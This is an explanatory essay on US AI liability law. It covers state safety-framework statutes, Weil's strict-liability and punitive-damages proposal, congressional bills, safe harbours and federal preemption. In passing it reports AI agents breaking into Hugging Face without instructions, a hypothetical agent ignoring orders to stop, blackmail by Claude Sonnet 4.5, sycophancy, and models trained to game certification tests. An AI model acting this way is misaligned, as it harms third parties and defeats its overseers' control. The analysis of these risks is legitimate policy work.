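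METR's review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. If METR is right, the main source of safety will disappear as models improve, unless alignment improves as well. That is a strong reason not to rely on alignment alone, but it hardly justifies relying on the courts instead, because damages cannot repair this kind of harm.

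Some alignment researchers would accept much of this. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but that he is still very worried about future ones. He wrote this before the break-ins came to light. Kutasov and colleagues concede that aligning superintelligent AI is still an unsolved problem, and that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

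### From voluntary frameworks to state law

Three states have turned parts of this approach into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also bans misleading statements about their compliance. The frameworks must describe how a company will prevent catastrophic risks, which means incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Such a law does not cover cases like that of the woman whose symptom checker missed her heart attack.

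New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act that closely follows California's statute, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, which has similar requirements and also mandates third-party audits from 2028. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one as a way for a few large states to set a national standard. Engine, which lobbies for startups, objects that rules designed for the largest developers also affect the small companies that build on their models.

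The attorney general enforces these statutes in California and New York, and neither act lets injured people sue for a violation. They would have to bring a claim under negligence, product liability or a consumer protection statute. A company's published framework might still help them, because a company that ignored its own safety plan will have trouble persuading a jury that it was careful.

SB 53 resembles consumer protection law more than its subject suggests. The state requires a company to make a public promise and holds the company to it, but doesn't decide how safe a model must be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it.

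In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards required by the company's own framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework required special safeguards for models in that category, in case they deceived people or sabotaged safety research.

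OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that this model could not. But it said that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

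Violations of SB 53 can lead to penalties in the millions of dollars. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and it is unclear whether anything came of the complaint. (California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face.)

The dispute shows a weakness in enforcing promises that companies write for themselves, because vaguer promises are harder to break. Companies can also promise less. Mowshowitz relays Calvin's criticism that Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, was the first company to write a separate and weaker "compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin says the framework contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei says the document is necessary for flexibility and that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

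Internal use is a serious omission if Calvin is right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that several kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. Checks before release would miss much of the danger from internal use.

Audits like those in Illinois could make it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows some of what an outsider can contribute. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for the review about AI systems that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

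## The case for stricter liability

A company can fully follow an audited safety plan and still sell a model that hurts someone. Under negligence law, the injured person usually bears the loss if the company took reasonable care. Supporters of stricter liability think the company should pay anyway. They see lawsuits as a good way to govern AI but think existing rules are too weak, especially for the largest risks.

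Their best-known advocate is Gabriel Weil, a law professor who worked mainly on climate change before he turned to AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two weaknesses in current American law: injured people must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. (Tort law is the law of civil wrongs, including negligence and product liability.)

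### What negligence leaves out

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner had been careless to leave it unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident without it (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so *P* should stand for how much the precaution lowers the probability. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but economists use it to work out how negligence law affects a company's choices.

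Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that does office work. Each year the agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a stranger's computer system and doing $100 million of damage. A monitoring system that costs $4 million a year would cut that chance to 4%, preventing an average of $6 million of damage a year (6% of $100 million). That is more than the system costs, so a careful developer would buy it. Before any spending on monitoring or damages, the agent earns the developer $7 million a year.

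With no liability, the developer has no financial reason to buy the monitoring. It keeps its $7 million, and strangers lose an average of $10 million a year.

Under negligence, the developer would owe an average of $10 million a year in damages if it skipped the monitoring, so it spends the $4 million on monitoring. It then owes nothing when the agent breaks in despite the monitoring, and strangers still lose an average of $4 million a year without compensation.

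Under strict liability, the developer pays for every break-in, however careful it was. With monitoring, its average cost is $8 million: $4 million for the system and $4 million in damages. Without monitoring, the cost is $10 million. The developer would choose monitoring, but $8 million is still more than the agent earns, so it takes the agent off the market.

| Rule | Developer's choice | Developer's average profit | Strangers' uncompensated losses | Profit minus losses |
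|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Sells without monitoring | $7 million | $10 million | −$3 million |
| Negligence | Sells with monitoring | $3 million | $4 million | −$1 million |
| Strict liability | Does not sell | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both liability rules make the monitoring worth buying, but they differ in whether they lead the developer to sell the agent at all. Economists call this an effect on the level of activity, and the economist Steven Shavell developed the argument. In a negligence case, a court asks how carefully a company ran its agents, but hardly ever whether it should have run fewer. Under strict liability, every additional agent adds to the damages the company expects to pay, so it has a reason to run only those whose earnings exceed the harm they cause. If the agent in the example earned $12 million, the developer would keep selling it, with monitoring, and have $4 million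 left after compensating everyone.

The table leaves out the agent's value to customers. If the agent were worth $5 million a year more to them than they paid for it, society would be better off with the agent on sale, even after counting the strangers' losses. The developer might raise its price to capture some of that value, but rarely all of it. Strict liability can therefore drive useful products off the market, which is a serious objection if AI's benefits spread well beyond the people who pay for it.

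The table also assumes that courts can recognise carelessness. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper about AI that gives legal help, explains why they often can't. AI systems are opaque, and developers know far more about them than injured people do, so proving fault and causation takes technical expertise and expensive access to the company's records, "if possible at all". A developer that expects to escape blame can skip the monitoring and save $4 million. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, though the injured person must still show that the agent caused the damage.

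Strict liability also gives companies a reason to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet. A court won't usually find a developer negligent for not using a technique that doesn't exist, which matters for alignment problems that nobody can yet solve. But potential victims have less reason to protect themselves if someone else will always pay. A business that could recover the full cost of every break-in might neglect its own security, unless courts reduced its damages when it was careless.

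### Harm larger than the company

Suppose the more profitable version of the agent, which earns $12 million, also has a flaw. Each year the flaw creates a one-in-1,000 chance that the agent will shut down payment systems across the country and do $50 billion of damage. Removing the flaw would cost $3 million a year and prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year, so under the Hand formula the developer should remove it.

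But the developer's assets are worth only $500 million, and it can't lose more than that. The flaw therefore costs the developer an average of $500,000 a year (one-thousandth of $500 million), much less than the $3 million it would cost to remove, so the developer leaves it in place even under strict liability. The repair would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $3 billion to lose.

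A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court might order. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* cites Shavell's point that such a company will ignore any potential liability beyond its assets. As a result, the company takes too little care, and victims aren't fully compensated. The problem is particularly acute for AI legal services because many of the companies that sell them are young and have little money.

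Larger developers can pay for larger accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether the companies building the most advanced models could pay about $20 billion in damages, an amount that insurers could cover in full or in large part. Some harms would exceed what any company or insurer could pay, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If so, strict liability alone would leave most of that harm unaddressed.

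### Weil's proposal

Weil would combine strict liability with punitive damages and compulsory insurance. He bases strict liability on an old rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can put other people at great risk even when those doing them are careful. Under this rule, people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must pay if the rubble or the tiger injures a neighbour, even if they took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI developers to these people and argues that developing frontier AI, the most capable models, is also abnormally dangerous.

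Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, reached a similar conclusion after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He argues that advanced AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. That delay might support an ordinary negligence claim just as well, since a careful company would presumably have noticed sooner. The stronger argument for strict liability is that such agents may remain dangerous even if their developer watches them closely.

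A court might not accept the comparison with blasting, because more people use AI every day, which makes it hard to call AI uncommon. But only a few companies develop frontier models, so the argument is more plausible for them than for the makers of ordinary apps. The company behind the symptom checker would probably face only negligence and product liability claims.

The most original part of the proposal deals with harms that nobody could pay for afterwards. Courts normally award punitive damages to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. If a smaller accident revealed that a company had risked a catastrophe, Weil would use them to charge the company for that risk, even though the catastrophe did not happen.

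Suppose the flaw in the office agent also causes near misses. About once every four years, the agent ignores an order to stop and does $1 million of damage before staff can disconnect it. A court would award the victim $1 million in compensation and add punitive damages for the risk of a $50 billion disaster. That risk amounts to $50 million a year on average, so the court would have to add about $200 million to each award to cover four years. Removing the flaw for $3 million a year would then cost far less than paying the damages.

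If a near miss had only a one-in-250 chance of happening each year, however, each award would have to be about $12.5 billion. The developer could pay only $500 million of that, so the threat of an award would cost it an average of $2 million a year. Adding the $500,000 a year from the disaster itself brings the total to $2.5 million, which is less than the $3 million it would cost to remove the flaw. Compulsory insurance is meant to deal with this problem. In February 2026, Weil was proposing insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). An insurer that might have to pay $12.5 billion would want to know about the flaw, and could charge much less once the developer had removed it. It could also refuse to cover the developer, and some insurers have already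 begun to exclude AI from their policies.

### Objections to the proposal

American courts may not be allowed to award punitive damages of this kind. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) calls Weil's use of them unprecedented and warns that it may violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The $200 million award in the example is 200 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Punishment for injuries that never happened would be even harder to justify. Congress or a state could authorize Weil's version by statute, but the statute would still have to be constitutional.

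Weil says he is highly confident in his account of existing law but admits that his proposals are "much more controversial". He adds that most objections come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or who think the proposals are not politically viable. The due process objection doesn't depend on either belief.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* also doubts that courts could find small harms that reliably indicate large risks, or that companies would take much more care in response to such an "oblique and noisy signal". For example, someone who already fears that humans will lose control of AI might see the Hugging Face attack as a very near miss, but Kapoor and Narayanan think it shows that society can notice dangerous behaviour long before it causes serious harm. A jury would have to put a figure on the risk of catastrophe even when experts disagree this much. A developer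 that couldn't predict the figure would have little idea how much to spend on safety.

Companies might also prevent the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. Suppose, in the example, that an improved off switch costing $1 million a year would stop the near misses but not the $50 billion disaster. The developer would buy the switch instead of paying $3 million to remove the flaw. It would never face a punitive award, and the public would lose the warning that near misses provide. Anthropic's narrow training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 against blackmail had a similar weakness.

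Weil accepts that this is a potential problem, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. The formula should put "heavy weight on the elasticity" between the two, meaning how much one falls when the other does. Under that rule, the near misses in the example would not justify punitive damages, because the cheapest way to prevent them is a switch that makes the disaster no less likely. This avoids rewarding a repair that leaves the larger risk unchanged, but it also gives the developer no reason to make one that reduces it. Weil's scheme needs small accidents that a company can't cheaply prevent without also reducing the larger danger, and nobody knows how common these will be.

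Some critics support liability but think AI should be governed mainly by regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law has limited ability to govern frontier AI and should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, that AI companies create risks for other people. But the two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest, because relying on liability would still require a legislature to make insurance compulsory and a public body to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to need more of it.

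*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a milder version of strict liability, modeled on the rules for nuclear power. After a catastrophe, the developer of a frontier model would have to pay whether or not it was at fault, but nobody else would be liable and the law would cap the total. The cap would make the risk easier to insure and help keep premiums affordable. Bankruptcy already limits what companies can pay, so a cap of $500 million would change nothing for the developer in the example. The capped version would help victims recover money up to the limit, but it would do little about harm above it, which Weil's punitive damages are meant to address. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would instead make the government the insurer of last resort, although it concedes that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

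### From AI safety to tort law

Weil's proposal appeals to some people who worry about catastrophe because it would make a company pay before the disaster. Their obvious objection to lawsuits is that damages may come too late. Weil explained the proposal in April 2024 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The host, Daniel Filan, first asked him what tort law is, since he expected most listeners to have no legal background (AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024)).

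Weil also wrote for online forums where many alignment researchers discuss their work. *Post series on "Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI"* recommended two of his posts to readers there. One summarised his 80-page law review article, and the other was about how technical researchers could help courts apply the punitive damages he proposed. These researchers may be better able than a jury to judge whether an agent that ignores an order to stop has an ordinary fault or one that could lead to something far worse.

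Liability also appeals politically to this group. A regulator has to decide how dangerous AI is before writing sensible rules. Under strict liability, a company that considers its models safe can release them and expect to pay little. If it is wrong, it has to pay for the damage. Punitive damages lose some of this advantage because a court would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster.

By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had drafted a model state bill to make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Supporters of stricter liability want new rules to govern lawsuits. The Trump administration, by contrast, prefers to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, which Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects to lead to conflicts over who pays.

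### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed at least four measures that would make it easier to hold AI companies liable. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could bring a case | What for | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Federal and state attorneys general, injured people, classes of injured people | Harm from careless design, poor warnings, broken express promises or dangerous defects | Bill introduced in September 2025 |
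| Hawley-Murphy bill | Prosecutors and civil claimants | Hacking by AI agents | Bill introduced around 30 September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Third parties harmed by AI | Damages from developers | Draft released on 7 October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (liability part) | Third parties harmed by a model | A model's unintended actions | Discussion draft released on 2 December 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), a bill from Democratic senator Dick Durbin and Republican senator Josh Hawley, would define every AI system as a product, so an injured person would not have to persuade a judge that an app counts as one. She could sue the developer in federal court even if she had bought nothing from it. As under the malfunction doctrine, a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive her rights or unreasonably limit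 their liability, which would help with the contracts that worry Tschider. States could still pass stronger protections.

Under strict liability, one of the bill's four grounds, a developer would be liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it had "exercised all possible care". But the injured person would still have to prove the defect and, for a claim of defective design, would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Weil's version would require neither. The bill also requires the defect to have been present when the developer sold or distributed the product, so it is doubtful whether Hugging Face could use this ground against OpenAI for agents that were still in testing.

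The bill does offer victims some protection when a developer is insolvent or a court can't reach it, because they can then hold the deployer liable to the same extent. A business choosing an AI supplier would therefore have a reason to check whether the supplier could pay damages. The protection would help little if both companies were small, and the bill doesn't require either to carry insurance.

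The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In March 2026, Sen. Blackburn's office published a much broader draft AI bill, and the section headings in its liability part match those of the Act.

The later proposals respond more directly to agents that act on their own. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Federal hacking law generally requires an intentional break-in, which is hard to prove against a company whose agent broke in without instructions. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the senators argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks. The threat of prosecution might also influence executives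 at a company that could easily afford the damages.

A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her draft CLAIM Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act combines liability with rules that apply before release. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. When they announced an outline in November, Jacobs's office emphasised safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft text would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

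A rule about unintended actions would fit the Hugging Face attack much better than a rule about defective products. The woman whose symptom checker missed her heart attack would probably gain nothing from a rule about unintended actions, because she was the app's user and not a third party.

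## The case for limiting lawsuits and setting one national rule

Opponents of the bills that would expand liability think AI companies already face enough legal risk, or too much. Some think judges can handle AI under existing law, so legislatures should leave it alone. Others want a new statute that protects developers from lawsuits if they meet a set standard, preferably one that applies nationwide.

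### Elevators and the case for doing less

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then bad legislation. One of his examples is the passenger elevator. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a platform high above a crowd in New York and had an assistant cut the rope, to show that his safety brake would stop the fall. A department store that installed an elevator in 1857 still had to remove it because customers wouldn't ride in it. When accidents led to lawsuits, judges mostly applied the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures wrote special rules anyway. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

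Dickinson thinks judges can deal with AI in the same way. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a phone company that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". It didn't matter that the words came from a mistake rather than an author. By the same reasoning, an AI company can be liable if careless design leads its chatbot to invent a criminal record for someone.

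He distrusts legislatures partly because they can't know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good detailed rules. Large companies also have the most to gain from shaping those rules, so they put the most effort into it. And because revising a rule is slow and legally risky for agencies, old rules stay in force after the technology has changed.

The elevator story is weaker evidence than it looks. The rules about women's working hours were silly, but states also regulated ropes and brakes, and early elevators killed people. Judges also have limited knowledge, since they learn about a technology only when somebody sues, and then only about one accident. The worry that large companies will shape the rules is harder to dismiss.

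Dickinson is still open to liability. He describes a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, where nobody can trace the error to a particular mistake. A court could leave the injured person to rely on private insurance, which he considers more efficient than strict liability. It could also presume carelessness from the kind of accident, or impose strict liability, which he calls "a viable path" for AI systems that physically injure people. He also mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and machines that do the same task. A judge who agreed with Dickinson about legislatures could therefore take a position on liability close to Weil's.

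Dickinson also agrees with Raji and colleagues that existing law already covers many AI failures, but they disagree about who should use it. Raji and colleagues want regulators to act against broken products, while Dickinson would rather have judges develop the law gradually and warns of biased government enforcement.

The Trump administration has a similar view of new statutes. Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected new AI laws in September 2026 and pointed to existing ones, as Charles (2026) reports in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*. In November, the Justice Department set up a group to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

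### What broad liability could cost

People who want to limit lawsuits doubt that juries can set sensible standards. Under negligence law, and in most design defect cases, a jury decides after an accident what the company should have done. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about a heart catheter that burst, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury sees the harm done by a dangerous design but not its benefits, because the patients it helped are not in court. A jury in the symptom checker case would hear from the woman with the damaged heart but not from the users whom the app sent to hospital in time. Juries in different states might also reach opposite verdicts on the same app, and the company can't design it to satisfy both.

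But the company's lawyers can tell the jury about those other users, and most courts ask juries to weigh a design's benefits against its risks. Carmakers and hospitals face the same uncertainty. A flexible standard also helps when nobody yet knows the right precautions, because a jury can consider a technique that engineers invented last month.

Small companies object to the cost of complying with different state laws. Engine, the startup lobby, counts more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in 45 states in the 2026 sessions, and says a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. If legal advice cost $50,000 a state, twelve states would cost $600,000, which is 30% of revenue for a startup that earns $2 million a year but a negligible share for OpenAI. Engine also objects to laws that let individuals sue, such as Oregon's chatbot law, arguing that they drive up costs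 and invite bad-faith claims.

By Engine's own count, lawmakers introduced close to 100 chatbot bills and at least a dozen became law, so most of those bills will never take effect. Every small company that sells nationwide also already has to follow 50 consumer protection statutes and 50 versions of tort law, whatever it sells. The burden on startups is a fair argument for making AI statutes more uniform, but overriding the older laws too would require a much stronger argument.

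Broad liability might also keep useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits led several vaccine manufacturers to stop production, and Congress, fearing shortages, limited manufacturers' liability in 1986. An AI symptom checker may do the most good for people who can't easily see a doctor, so they would lose the most if lawsuits led the company to withdraw it or double its price.

When Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers, it also set up a programme to compensate people injured by vaccines, so they did not have to bear the cost of protecting everyone else. Limiting lawsuits against AI developers without such a programme would leave people injured by their products to pay their own medical bills. The case for limiting lawsuits is also unusually strong for vaccines because they benefit people who never take them. Some AI products may have similar benefits, but an app that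 gives bad advice mostly affects its own users.

The best argument for protecting developers in particular is that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The firm that licensed its model for the symptom checker may have thousands of business customers and know little about any of them. It can't test the model for every job, and it doesn't write the apps' advertising or decide which symptoms they ask about.

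Tort law already makes some allowance for this. Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and a company that supplies a sound component is generally not liable just because someone else built a bad product around it. But developers can foresee that people will ask AI models about chest pain, and if the fault lies in the model, the app company may be unable to find or fix it. The argument therefore supports dividing responsibility between developers and deployers, but gives little support to shielding both.

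### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would make the standard predictable by setting it before anyone gets hurt. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, is the best-known proposal. The state's attorney general would have licensed private organisations to write safety standards and certify AI models that met them. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers protection in later lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. According to Engine, a 2026 Virginia law directs a state commission to study whether independent organisations could assess AI systems against best-practice standards.

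The design answers some of Dickinson's objections to legislation. Legislators would not have to write technical rules, and a private body could update its standards much faster than an agency can. Developers would also have a reason to accept safety checks that are mostly voluntary today.

An injured person would lose more under a stronger shield. Suppose a certifier tests the symptom checker on recorded heart attacks in 200 men and 100 women, and requires it to catch 90% overall. The checker catches 190 of the men's and 80 of the women's, or 270 out of 300, so it passes even though it misses one woman in five. Under a complete shield, the woman with the damaged heart would lose her case even if the company had known about the gap. A weaker safe harbour would only create a presumption that a certified company had been careful, which she could use the test results to rebut.

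A certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. A state could revoke a lax certifier's licence, but it might discover the problem only after several accidents. Companies would also have a strong reason to train their models for the certification test.

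American courts have long been reluctant to let an industry define its own duty of care. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners of tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few other tugs carried them. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Under a complete safe harbour, the tug owners could have won by showing that they met the industry's standard.

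### How federal law displaces state law

A state's safe harbour does little to protect a company sued under another state's law. Developers who want protection in every state need Congress to pass a law. Congress can override state law under the US Constitution, a power called preemption.

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. The law in the catheter case barred states from imposing their own safety "requirements" on medical devices if those requirements differed from the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that the duties enforced through tort claims were also requirements, so the patient could not sue over a device that had passed the strictest federal review.

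Preemption is implied when Congress has not addressed the question but the federal and state laws can't work together. A company may be unable to obey both, or the state law may obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. Occasionally federal regulation is so thorough that states can't add their own rules.

When Congress hasn't said whether a federal law blocks tort claims, courts usually allow them. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient had lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label, but the Supreme Court let her keep her award because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning on its own. Two years later, the Court ruled for makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand-name label and so could not have obeyed both federal labeling rules and state tort law.

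Congress often adds a saving clause to preserve other kinds of law. Tort claims usually survive under such a clause, but not always. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. The federal statute stated that meeting a safety standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the law that judges develop case by case. The Supreme Court still rejected her claim, five to four, because regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints.

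Under these cases, a federal duty to publish a safety plan would probably not affect the woman's claim. An approval system such as the one in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get permission before releasing an advanced model, is riskier for injured people because a developer could argue that a jury was second-guessing a deliberate government choice. Congress could prevent that argument with a clearly worded saving clause.

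### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but that attempt failed amid bipartisan opposition, according to Engine.

President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes "50 different regulatory regimes" and requires the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gives the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose some federal broadband money. It also directs the president's advisers to draft legislation for Congress,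 but they may not propose overriding state laws on child safety, state governments' own use of AI, or certain other subjects. Consumer protection and tort law are not among the named exceptions.

An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, as Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains, so the administration needs a court to accept its arguments. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), likewise wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

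The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). Colorado became the administration's main target.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April to block it, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit two weeks later. This was the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department based its argument on the constitutional right to equal protection rather than on preemption. It argued that the law violated this right by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant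 to promote diversity.

No court ruled on that argument. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked to suspend the deadlines in the case, and that a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the law. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement based mostly on notice and disclosure. The administration got much of what it wanted without establishing that it had the power to demand it. That may encourage other states to back down, but a state that refuses can still fight the first real test case.

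### A consumer protection statute against state AI laws

The order also directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 in July to seek comments on a proposed statement, almost four months after the order's deadline.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the FTC's theory that companies have led consumers to expect their AI systems to aim for accuracy and objectivity. A company that deliberately steers its model towards another, undisclosed goal may therefore deceive consumers, even if it does so to comply with state law. In the FTC's view, a state law that pushes companies to do this, such as Colorado's AI law, is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

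One weakness of the theory is that the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving consumers by disclosing the steering prominently. A company could therefore comply with both Colorado's law and federal law by telling its users what it had done, which leaves little conflict for a court to resolve. It is also doubtful that an anti-discrimination law makes a model's outputs untruthful. A bank that stopped using postcodes to score loan applicants would make different predictions, but it wouldn't have to make a false statement.

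The statement offers less on unreliable products than its title suggests. The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from "hallucinations", the false answers that models give because of technical limits, and is generally less concerned about hallucinations. An app that missed heart attacks because its model was poor would not fit the theory, although the company's claim about nurses could still be deceptive in the ordinary way. Sycophancy might fit better, because a company that knowingly trained its model to please users even when that made it less accurate would be pursuing a goal that few users expect.

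EPIC told the agency that it had no authority to preempt state law. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government should not make itself the "arbiter of truth". Their complaint is also a problem for Dickinson, who prefers old, general laws like Section 5 to new AI statutes. Section 5's generality did not stop the FTC from using it against a state law the president disliked. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

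### What Congress is considering

Proposals in Congress became narrower during 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Their later FRONTIER Act would have blocked only new state obligations on developers in three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Its saving clauses protected generally applicable law and rules for deployers, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under that bill, the woman's negligence claim would very likely have survived. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

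Senate majority leader John Thune, fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile drafting a bill that would override state AI laws and, in exchange, impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, explains that companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

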